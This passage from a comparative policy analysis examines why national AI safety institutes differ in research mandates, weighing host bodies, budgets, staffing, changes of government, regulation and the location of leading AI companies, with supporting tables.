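| Singapore | The Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University, with support from the government's digital development agency | Testing, safer design and deployment of models, and ways to show where AI-generated content came from | An exercise in which testers attacked a frontier model | Mostly |
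| South Korea | The Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a state research institute | Research on risks, policy, evaluation methods, safety technology and standards | Part in the international network's 2025 tests of language models in ten languages, including Korean | Yes |
| France | A grouping that includes the computer science institute Inria and the national measurement laboratory, LNE | Research on evaluation methods, systemic risks and security | Part in the network's 2025 tests of AI agents | Too many hosts to tell |
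| India | A network of universities and other institutions under the technology ministry's IndiaAI Mission | Projects on subjects such as bias, privacy and deepfakes | A project at two institutes of technology to detect deepfakes | Partly |

Singapore is a useful case because the host came before the institute. A research centre for technologies of trust opened in June 2022 with a grant of S$50 million (US$37 million at the time), and the government made it the country's AI safety institute two years later. Its functions as a safety institute include designing safer models, which is mitigation research, as one would expect from a university. CFG, however, lists the digital development agency as the institute's parent. That agency also promotes the industry, so anyone who took it to be the host would have expected more testing and less science.

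South Korea fits best. The government opened its institute in November 2024 inside a state laboratory with a long record in telecommunications research, and gave it separate teams for policy, evaluation and safety research. The country's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, allows the science ministry to operate such an institute and lists research on safety technology among the institute's tasks. Congress has never given the US centre that function by law. The Korean output in the table is evaluation, though, and the law doesn't show how much safety technology the staff have developed.

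The French case shows a weakness in the host-body explanation. In May 2024 Inria and LNE announced a joint programme to research and develop tests for general-purpose models, as CSIS reported. In January 2025 the government grouped both with its cybersecurity agency and a body of experts on digital regulation, and called the result the national institute for AI evaluation and security, without creating a new legal entity. LNE does much the same job in France as NIST does in the US, while Inria is a research institute. The grouping's focus on evaluation can be credited to LNE, but a focus on alignment could have been credited to Inria, so the host-body explanation doesn't explain much here.

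India announced its institute in January 2025 as a hub with partner institutions around it. The partners choose projects that match their expertise, so the network's work ranges across deepfakes, bias and making models forget selected data. Some of this work reduces risks instead of only measuring them. The ministry decides which projects to pay for, an arrangement similar to Canada's, so its priorities probably matter as much as the laboratories' habits.

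Japan's institute and the AI Office also fit this explanation, since Japan's sits in an agency known for cybersecurity and exams, and the AI Office sits in a department that enforces law. But most governments chose the host and the mandate together. South Korea could have put its institute in a ministry, and the Commerce Department could have proposed a new research laboratory. If a government picks a research institute as host because it wants research, the host fits the mandate but didn't cause it. Singapore and the EU are better evidence than South Korea because their hosts already had other duties when they took on the safety work.

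### Budgets and staff

Money might be a simpler explanation for the difference. Alignment research needs specialists and computing power, and the UK institute can afford more of both. In the November 2026 story carried by ABC News, the Associated Press puts the US centre's budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the UK institute's.

| Institute | Annual budget, in US dollars | Technical staff |
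|---|---|---|
| UK institute | $80–90 million | More than 100 |
| US centre | $10 million, or about $15 million with a loan | About 30 (estimate) |
| Canadian institute | $7 million | Unclear; most of its researchers work for other bodies |
| Japanese institute | Unclear | About 30 in all roles in late 2025 |
| AI Office | Unclear; $48 million to set up | 36 in the unit that evaluates frontier models |

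The table's figures predate the increases that the British and Canadian governments announced in 2026. The Canadian and EU sums use the exchange rates of 31 December 2024, when C$1 was worth about US$0.70 and €1 about US$1.04. The Canadian figure spreads the original C$50 million evenly over five years. If the second C$50 million also has to last five years and overlaps with the first, Canada will spend about US$14 million a year, roughly as much as the US.

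The British figure comes from two comparisons that use different totals for the US centre. The Associated Press's ratio of one to eight, applied to $10 million, implies $80 million. Transformer's report of July 2026 gives the UK institute almost six times the US centre's funding, using an American total of $15 million, which implies a little under $90 million. The extra $5 million is half of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years. IFP, a think tank that wants the centre to have more money, notes that the loan was for evaluation tools, tests of models and safeguards, best practices and "relevant technical research", so even the loan did not exclude research on remedies.

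The American staff figure is less certain. Transformer reports that the UK's AI Security Institute has more than three times as many staff as the US centre. The Star puts the UK institute's staff at roughly 100, which would give the US centre about 30. But the institute says it has more than 100 technical staff, plus policy and operations teams, so the American number could be higher. It can hardly exceed 82, the number of full-time equivalents that NIST budgeted for all its AI work in 2026.

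Staff costs point to the same range. IFP estimates that a technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, including overheads. At that rate, $10 million would pay for about 28 people and leave nothing for outside contracts or large experiments.

The funding gap is also growing. Pinsent Masons lists £240 million for the UK institute in the 2025 spending review, and the chancellor added £120 million in October 2026. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* converts that addition to $161 million, which is 16 times the US centre's regular annual budget.

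The UK institute's extra staff seem to help its testing. Transformer found that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with their latest models listed several vulnerabilities discovered by the UK institute and none by the US centre. The centre may have reported faults privately, especially after officials stopped it from publishing, so the comparison probably understates its work.

### Pay and the power to hire

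The official pay limits for researchers at the UK institute and in the US government are similar. According to The Star, UK institute staff below senior leadership can earn up to £145,000 (about $195,000). The ordinary US federal pay scale in Washington topped out at $195,200 in 2025, though IFP says NIST can pay senior scientists more through special appointments.

NIST plans to pay less than the limit. Its budget request for 2027 includes 34 new posts for the centre, and most of the scientists and engineers would earn either $143,913 or $169,279. The British maximum is £145,000, but many people at the UK institute must also earn less than that, so the figures are not directly comparable. In either country, a leading researcher could earn many times as much at an AI company. The Star reports that some of the British staff gave up pay packages worth millions for what they called a "tour of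 duty". Kratsios used the same phrase in July when he told Congress that the US centre needed to recruit talented people for limited periods (FedScoop, *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*).

Salaries also make up a small part of the proposed American expansion. The 34 posts would cost about $4.9 million in a full year, out of an increase of $16 million. Raising these salaries by half would add around $2.5 million before benefits. The House bill would relax the pay rules for 15 specialists, which could help with a few senior appointments. The larger sums, however, would go to testing, equipment and contracts.

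The US and UK institutes differ more clearly in their citizenship rules than in pay. The US centre accepts only American citizens, which excludes some of the people who work in American AI laboratories. The UK institute's red team leader, Xander Davies, is an American who chose London over a job in San Francisco. The EU's AI Office has a similar limit to the US centre, because EU staff rules normally require citizenship of a member state. Canada avoids much of the problem by paying professors who keep their university jobs.

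Permission to hire doesn't help an institute that has no open posts. At the end of September 2026, the US centre's careers page said all six of its teams were "not hiring at this time", although one took research fellows through the National Academies. The Associated Press reported that the centre had already lost staff, and a few departures can end a project in an institute of about 30 people.

Politics can also limit recruitment from AI companies. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, ran the centre for four days before he was removed, which Transformer links partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. The UK institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, had been an early investor in Anthropic, but he sold his stake after he joined and kept the job. A scientist considering public service might reasonably conclude that the UK government would manage conflicts arising from an industry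 background, while the US government could end an appointment over them.

The US centre did have expertise in alignment. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead alignment research on language models at OpenAI. The UK institute's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, had worked there too, and in 2018 the two men helped invent debate, the method that the UK alignment team now studies. By mid-2026 both held senior scientific posts at their institutes, but Irving had a government programme for developing debate, while the US centre's functions did not mention it. Christiano was only one expert, but his presence makes it hard to blame the narrow US mandate on a shortage of suitable scientists.

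### Whether money shapes the mandate

A small budget can narrow a mandate, since a director with 30 staff and a queue of new models to test will not start a ten-year study of honesty. The mandate may also limit the budget, because ministers who want an institute only to run tests may see no reason to give it £60 million a year.

The American record gives little support to either version. Congress provided $10 million in each fiscal year from 2024 to 2026, while the Commerce Department widened the centre's research functions and then narrowed them. Funding neither caused these changes nor changed because of them.

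Britain's original £100 million came in April 2023, seven months before the government set out the institute's research function, so early money made an ambitious mandate possible. In 2025 the order was reversed. The institute announced its move into mitigation in March, and the £240 million followed in June. This suggests the broader work helped justify the larger budget, although the government may have settled both in the same negotiations.

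In the American budget request for 2027, the tasks were clearly set before the funding. NIST asked to add $16 million to a base of $11 million for work under the AI Action Plan. Of the increase, $11 million would pay for rapid testing of American and foreign models, and $5 million for research on frontier models and publishing evaluations. The target for published reports in 2027 would double from four to eight. The increase would not fund a programme on remedies, because the administration had not asked the centre to run one. Even with more money, the centre could not meet the publication target while the halt on model reports lasted.

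The think tank IFP estimates that the centre's $15 million was too little even for its narrow mandate. This suggests that the narrow mandate doesn't explain the small budget. IFP priced each of the centre's tasks, which are mostly evaluation, monitoring and standards, and estimated that a minimal version would cost $26 million a year and the full set $84 million. The UK institute spends about as much as the higher figure on a much broader mandate, but the amounts are similar partly because IFP used that institute as one of its models for staffing.

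American budgets also depend on factors largely unrelated to the centre's work. Transformer attributes the $20 million in the House bill to a procedural ceiling on what the committee could authorise. The administration proposed to cut NIST's total budget by more than half in 2027 while more than doubling the centre's. Much of the cut came from ending one-off projects chosen by Congress, but NIST also proposed reductions in quantum science, biotechnology and basic measurement. The proposal to expand the centre while shrinking its host is hard to reconcile with the idea that the centre's small budget reflects a lack of interest in its work.

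Canada is the best evidence that an institute can have a research purpose on a modest budget. Its institute started with about $7 million a year, less than the US centre, but the government still gave it the job of developing ways to make AI safer. The four alignment projects of February 2026 each cost C$165,000 (about $115,000) for the first year. The US centre could have paid for eight projects of that size with a tenth of its regular budget.

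A small budget affects what kind of research is possible, and the Canadian grants cover little computing. Seven million dollars would not pay for both the grants and a large team to test every new frontier model. A government with that budget has to choose, and Canada chose mainly grants. The US had slightly more money and put testing first.

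## Explaining the choices by politics, regulation and the AI industry

Politics might explain why the Commerce Department widened the US centre's research functions in 2024 and narrowed them in 2025, since neither the host body nor the funding does. New governments may have brought different views of AI risk, or ministers may have lost interest in safety and turned to security. The research governments want may also depend on their AI laws, or on whether the leading AI companies are based in their country.

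### Changes of government

Ministers decide what an institute may study, and political parties disagree about how dangerous AI is and how far the state should interfere with it. If these disagreements shaped the institutes' mandates, the mandates should change soon after a new party takes office.

Comparing the US before and after Donald Trump replaced Joe Biden in January 2025 is a better test of this than comparing the US with the UK. The two countries differ in host body, budget, law, industry and politics, and any of these differences could have produced the narrower American mandate. Most of these factors stayed the same in the US when the president changed. The centre remained in NIST on the same budget, Congress passed no law about it, and the leading developers were the same companies. Less than five months after Trump took office, the Commerce Department tied the centre's research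 to national security and the needs of industry.

The officials responsible presented this as a deliberate break with the Biden administration's approach. According to MeriTalk, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained that people had long used "censorship and regulations" under "the guise of national security". Under Biden, the centre's first director had said its vision centred on reducing the risks of AI models.

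A comparison over time has its own weakness, because other things changed in the same months. DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, and any president might then have told the centre to examine Chinese models. The UK is a rough control. British ministers saw the same advances in AI and the same Chinese competition, and that spring their institute expanded its research on remedies. Events abroad may therefore explain why the US centre gained a new subject, but they didn't force a government to narrow its safety research.

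The American case is also harder to compare after spring 2026. Reuters relays a report that around April Lutnick invited two White House officials, Michael Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, to manage the centre jointly with him. NIST still formally hosted the centre but no longer had the same control over it. This change came too late to affect the new functions of June 2025, but it may well have affected the halt to publication a year later, since Cairncross was reportedly one of the officials who ordered it.

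Rishi Sunak's Conservative government founded the UK's institute. Keir Starmer's Labour government inherited it in July 2024, and Andy Burnham, also Labour, succeeded Starmer in the summer of 2026. Starmer's arrival is the closest British parallel to Trump's, because the governing party changed. But Labour kept the institute's research function, and eight months after Starmer took office, the institute announced its move into mitigation and alignment.

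In the transcript that Byrne posted, Burnham tells MPs that founding the institute was "credit to Rishi Sunak" and calls it a "global asset". This is more praise than a party leader needs to give, and politicians seldom give opponents credit for something they plan to dismantle. The agreement between the parties may be older than the institute. In July 2023, four months before it opened, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark observed in *What should the UK's £100 million Foundation Model Taskforce do?* that both main British parties seemed to recognise the importance of AI (Clark, 2023).

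The table sets the main changes in both countries against changes of leader.

| Change to the mandate | Date | New leader in the previous 12 months? | Effect on research |
|---|---|---|---|
| US: technical research becomes a task | May 2024 | No | Wider |
| UK: move into mitigation and alignment | March 2025 | Yes, with a change of party | Wider |
| US: research tied to security and industry | June 2025 | Yes, with a change of party | Narrower |
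| US: halt to public reports on models | June 2026 | No | Narrower |
| UK: more money, and a new purpose of developing standards | October 2026 | Yes, from the same party | Probably wider |

Three of the five changes came after a new leader took office, but only one of the three narrowed the research. A change of government seems to matter when the parties disagree about AI, as they did in the US. Labour's election could also explain the British expansion of 2025, but the institute gave a technical reason, that AI capabilities were advancing faster than work to make AI safe.

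The British and American mandates already differed in November 2023, when Sunak and Biden were both in office and warning about the risks of advanced AI, so no change of government can explain that difference.

### From safety to security

In 2025 both governments took "safety" out of their institute's name and put national security at the centre of its work. This could narrow research because security officials mostly deal with adversaries and threats they can already demonstrate, whereas alignment researchers often study a danger that has not yet appeared. Security work also tends to be secret, which keeps outside scientists from building on it.

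The US fits this explanation well. Its centre focuses on "demonstrable risks" and halted its public reports, reportedly for security reasons.

The UK contradicts it, because its institute began hiring for research on remedies the month after it put "security" in its name.

The UK institute also changed less in 2025 than its new name suggested. The UK government had stated in the founding paper that "both AI safety and security are in scope". Security officials and alignment researchers had been advising the same team even earlier, well over a year before the change of name. The Frontier AI Taskforce named seven advisers in September 2023, three of them from national security: a deputy national security adviser, the director of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, and the chief scientific adviser for national security. Two others were AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano, the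 alignment specialist who later joined the US centre.

The turn towards security better explains which harms the institutes stopped studying. The UK institute stopped working on bias and the US centre stopped working on authenticating AI-generated content, while Canada, which made no such turn in 2025, funded research on how AI treats different dialects. A government focused on security seems likely to stop research on harms that seem social rather than caused by hostile actors, but it still has to decide whether its scientists may work on remedies for the remaining harms.

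That decision depends partly on what a government counts as a threat to the country. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) reports Burnham's core principle as "humans must always retain control over AI systems", and presents it alongside measures against cyberattacks. Alignment research counts as security research if losing control of AI is a security threat, but the US centre's stated functions do not mention loss of control.

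### Binding rules and voluntary rules

Regulation might shape research more directly. A government with binding rules needs evidence that will stand up when a company challenges it, so it should want research that supports enforcement. A government that relies on companies to behave well voluntarily should want guidance that they will choose to follow. Neither would have much reason to look for new remedies itself.

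| Jurisdiction | Rules for developers | Research the explanation would lead one to expect | Actual mandate | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Binding | Evidence for enforcement | Measurement for enforcement | Good |
| Japan | Mostly voluntary | Guidance | Guides and coordination | Good |
| US | Mostly voluntary | Guidance | Standards and evaluation | Good |
| UK | Mostly voluntary | Guidance | Evaluation, mitigation and alignment | Poor |
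| Canada | Mostly voluntary | Guidance | Evaluation, plus paid research on mitigation and alignment | Poor |
| South Korea | Binding | Evidence for enforcement | Evaluation, standards and safety technology | Partial |

The EU is the best example of regulation shaping a research mandate. *From Safety to Innovation* (Iyer, 2024) repeats the judgement of Araujo and colleagues that the AI Office has a "much broader and stronger mandate" than the first institutes. That is true of its legal powers, but its research mandate is narrower than the British institute's. Both differences follow from the Office's job of enforcing a law.

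Japan fits too, since its AI law sets no fines and its institute writes voluntary guides. However, Iyer reports that NIST's voluntary framework for managing AI risks influenced Japan's guidelines. Japan may therefore have chosen guidance partly by following the US, which would make the two countries somewhat weaker evidence than two independent cases.

The explanation does not fit the UK or Canada, whose governments have no binding rules for frontier models but pay for research on remedies. South Korea also counts against it, though less strongly. The Korean AI law lists research on safety technology among the tasks of the country's institute, so a legislature can pass binding rules and still want its scientists to look for solutions.

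### The missing British AI bill

British ministers have repeatedly explained why the country has no AI law, and the government's research institute is part of their explanation.

Sunak set out the original reasoning on 26 October 2023, a week before the Bletchley Park summit. In the transcript *UK Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's speech on AI*, he says the British answer is "not to rush to regulate" and calls this a point of principle, since he wanted to encourage innovation. ITPro's *Rishi Sunak’s stance on AI goes against the demands of businesses* also quotes him giving a practical reason, asking how the government could "write laws that make sense for something we don’t yet fully understand". Reuters' *UK's Sunak says governments, not companies, should assess AI risks* reports that the government was instead building the capability to "understand and evaluate the safety of AI models".

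In Britain, research came first and was meant to make a sensible law possible. Under its founding paper, the institute would not regulate anyone, but its findings would inform regulation. The EU did nearly the reverse, passing a law that then created a need for research.

Before it won the 2024 election, Labour promised binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models. It had not introduced a bill for them by December 2026, and its ministers had given new reasons for waiting. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said at the party's 2026 conference that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, reports his argument that Britain lacks the energy and data centres to build superintelligence, and that copyright law already makes it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. John Buyers,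 a partner at the law firm CMS, told a partner publication of Breese's outlet that Narayan was "overstating the position". A developer who trains a model on unlicensed material risks a civil lawsuit, which is different from a ban. Even a complete ban on building such models in Britain would not cover the American models that people there already use.

A few days later Narayan explained better what he thought the institute was for. In his speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), he recalled that Parliament had passed laws to protect children in factories in the early nineteenth century, but they achieved little because the state could not enforce them. In 1833 the government created an inspectorate with four inspectors for thousands of mills. He concluded that protecting people takes "institutions with deep expertise" as well as laws. His example also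 weakens his argument, because the four inspectors had a law to enforce but little expertise, while the AI Security Institute has over a hundred technical experts but no such law.

Ministers' reason for waiting has changed since Sunak was prime minister. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government now wants agreement on common safeguards through the G20 before it introduces its own law. On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, told the BBC that Britain could lose access to frontier models if it passed such a law. Constantin's *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (2026) reports that he also opposed legally requiring independent testing before release. Corbett's *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (2026) reports that he said it was "not as easy" as passing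 a law and seeing the risks disappear.

In 2023 the government said it knew too little to legislate. By 2026 it knew much more, largely because of the institute, but now worried about losing access to the models the institute was studying. Constantin cites a report in The Guardian that officials feared a new regulator could end the institute's early access to American models. If so, protecting the institute's research became a reason not to pass the law that the research was supposed to inform.

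The fear is reasonable, but voluntary access is not secure either. The institute lost access to new models for 17 days in September 2026, although no British law had prompted the loss. The Labour MP Liam Byrne disagrees with Reynolds for another reason, arguing that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain, wherever it is built. A company could avoid those terms only by giving up its British customers, though an American developer might accept that loss.

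The government's position may also be less settled than Reynolds suggested. In October it proposed a new clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, interprets the clause as giving ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. When the Prime Minister's Office described the bill at the end of November, it mentioned essential services, data centres, managed IT providers and the reporting of serious attacks within 24 hours, but no power over AI developers. If Parliament passes the clause and Smith's interpretation is right, Britain will become a new test of the explanation from regulation. If that explanation is correct, the UK institute is likely to spend more of its time on evidence that can support an official order, and less on open-ended research.

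### Where the leading companies are

The most powerful models come mainly from American companies. The US government can leave much of the safety research to those companies, which have the models, the computing power and most of the specialists. It may also hesitate to burden an industry that it wants to outcompete China's. Countries without leading developers have little power over these companies, so they have more reason to build their own expertise and use it to gain influence. On this view, Britain funded a good research institute to gain a say in decisions about AI.

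British ministers have come close to saying this. In the founding paper, the UK government wrote that the institute would make the country a "global hub for safety research" and so deepen its stake in a "strategically important technology". The second progress report of the Frontier AI Taskforce described a government team able to test frontier models as "a crucial step towards meaningful accountability and governance of frontier AI companies". Three years later, Narayan said that no country could deal with AI alone but that Britain would play its part "by virtue of our capability". In November 2026 Burnham offered the institute's expertise to other countries and asked the institute to publish details of possible international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami.

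However, none of these officials said that Britain does research because it lacks leading companies, and in 2023 they put more weight on the need for independent testing. Sunak complained that the only people testing the safety of AI were the organisations developing it, which had an incentive to compete on speed. Ian Hogarth, the taskforce's chair, wanted a "neutral third party" to develop the tests. This reason applies at least as strongly to the US, where most of those organisations are. It is also a reason to evaluate models, but it does not explain why the government wanted research on remedies as well.

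The founding paper's rule about underexplored research is a better explanation. Under this rule, the British also leave research to developers, as long as the developers are doing it. Unlike the Americans, they concluded that companies were leaving important work undone, and they made a government body responsible for doing it.

Britain also has a leading developer, since Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. Clark named this as one source of the country's "potentially unusual influence", along with its universities and its position between the US and the EU. The explanation can still hold if what matters is control of a developer rather than its location, because DeepMind belongs to an American company and a British minister can't direct its research.

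In the US, the evidence that the government leaves safety to companies is recent. Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that Trump met the heads of AI companies at the White House at the end of September 2026 and said they had signed a voluntary accord under which the industry would, in effect, police itself. The accord fits the explanation, but it came almost three years after the US centre received a mandate for standards and testing. In 2024, several of the largest companies had wanted a stronger centre with a basis in law. American companies led the field both when the Commerce Department widened the centre's research and when it narrowed it, so their lead can't explain the reversal.

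Countries without leading AI developers can choose guidance, law or research. Japan is the clearest example of one that did not choose research. It has no developer in the leading group and would have as much to gain from expertise as Britain did, yet its government banned the Japanese institute from research and development. The EU also has few leading developers, but the Commission relies on its legal powers over a market that companies want to sell in.

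Influence through expertise doesn't require alignment research either. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* credits the institute's close relationships with developers for the country's "key role" in fixing vulnerabilities before release. Institutes find such vulnerabilities through testing, and a company can use the result within weeks. The industry explanation therefore accounts for the British institute's size and technical strength better than for three teams working on remedies and a fund for alignment research.

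### The international network after the American shift

The history of the international network gives some idea of how far the American change of policy spread.

In their November 2024 mission statement, the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes described themselves as technical organisations that would help people understand the risks of advanced AI and "suggest solutions". They wanted a common understanding of "risks and mitigations" and listed four priorities: research, testing, guidance and the inclusion of countries at all levels of development.

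A year later the members met in San Diego, alongside the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, and renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name dropped "safety", as the US centre's had six months earlier. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced the change on 9 December 2025, and the network still uses the name.

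The network's work also narrowed. In early 2026, the AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reported that the network had "re-focused" on the science of evaluation. The paper listed eight points on which members agreed, such as setting a clear objective before running an evaluation, allowing others to repeat it, reporting uncertainty in the results, and checking whether safeguards work in different languages. Its five open questions were also all about evaluation, including whether every evaluator should start from a risk model, a theory of how the measured ability could cause real-world harm.

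When the members met again in Seoul in July 2026, they had completed their first guidance for outside evaluators, and three institutes had written answers to the open questions. Singapore's institute considered how to test a whole AI system, including the software around the model, in an environment that resembles real use. The French institute advised evaluators with little money to identify first which decision their work would inform and what result would change it. They could then start with light tests and go deeper only if those found something. The Canadian institute wrote about what evaluators should disclose. All three pieces are useful to a testing team, but none is about how to make a model safer.

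The official reasons for the network's change were long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. Neither the announcement nor Narayan, who spoke of making trust "the foundation of progress", mentioned American policy. The US may still have influenced the change. Its centre could do everything in the new agenda under its June 2025 functions, and the AI Security Institute notes that the guidance builds on a NIST document. Members may well have preferred an agenda that kept the US involved.

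Evaluation was also the only technical work that every member could share. The Japanese institute was not allowed to do research and development, and the AI Office had a mandate only for measurement. These limits already existed in 2024, though, when the members still listed research on risks as a priority. The American shift is therefore a likely cause of the narrower agenda, but no official has confirmed this.

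The members' own research mandates did not narrow when the network's did. South Korea's law, which includes the task of developing safety technology, took effect in January 2026, the month after the network's announcement. In February the Canadian programme announced its four alignment projects, and the UK institute, which now coordinates the network, continued its own alignment work. The US centre had received its narrower functions before the network changed. Members had agreed from the start to cooperate only "in line with our mandates", so the shorter shared agenda did not limit their work at home.

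Research on remedies has no place in the network, and some members do it elsewhere. The Australian, Canadian and British institutes all take part in the Alignment Project, which is separate from the network. Institutes with the permission and the money can still cooperate on alignment, but in a smaller group without the US centre or the AI Office.

### Ranking the four explanations

Of the four explanations, a change of government holds up best. It is the only one that explains a change within one country while the host body, the budget and the industry stayed the same, and Lutnick's statements support it. However, a new government does not always want a new mandate, as Labour showed in 2024.

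Regulation is the second-best explanation. It fits the AI Office well, since the legal texts set out the purpose of its research, and it fits Japan and the US fairly well. But it predicts the wrong choices for the UK and Canada, and Sunak's reasoning shows that a government can want more research because it is not ready to regulate.

The industry explanation is a close third. Unlike regulation, it explains why British ministers from both parties have valued the institute's expertise so highly and worried about its access to models. Japan is evidence against it, as are DeepMind's London headquarters and the change in the American institute's mandate while the companies stayed where they were.

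The shift towards security is the weakest of these explanations. Britain and the US both made it in the same year but then moved in opposite directions on mitigation research, so something else must have caused the difference. The shift does help to explain why the UK institute no longer studies bias.
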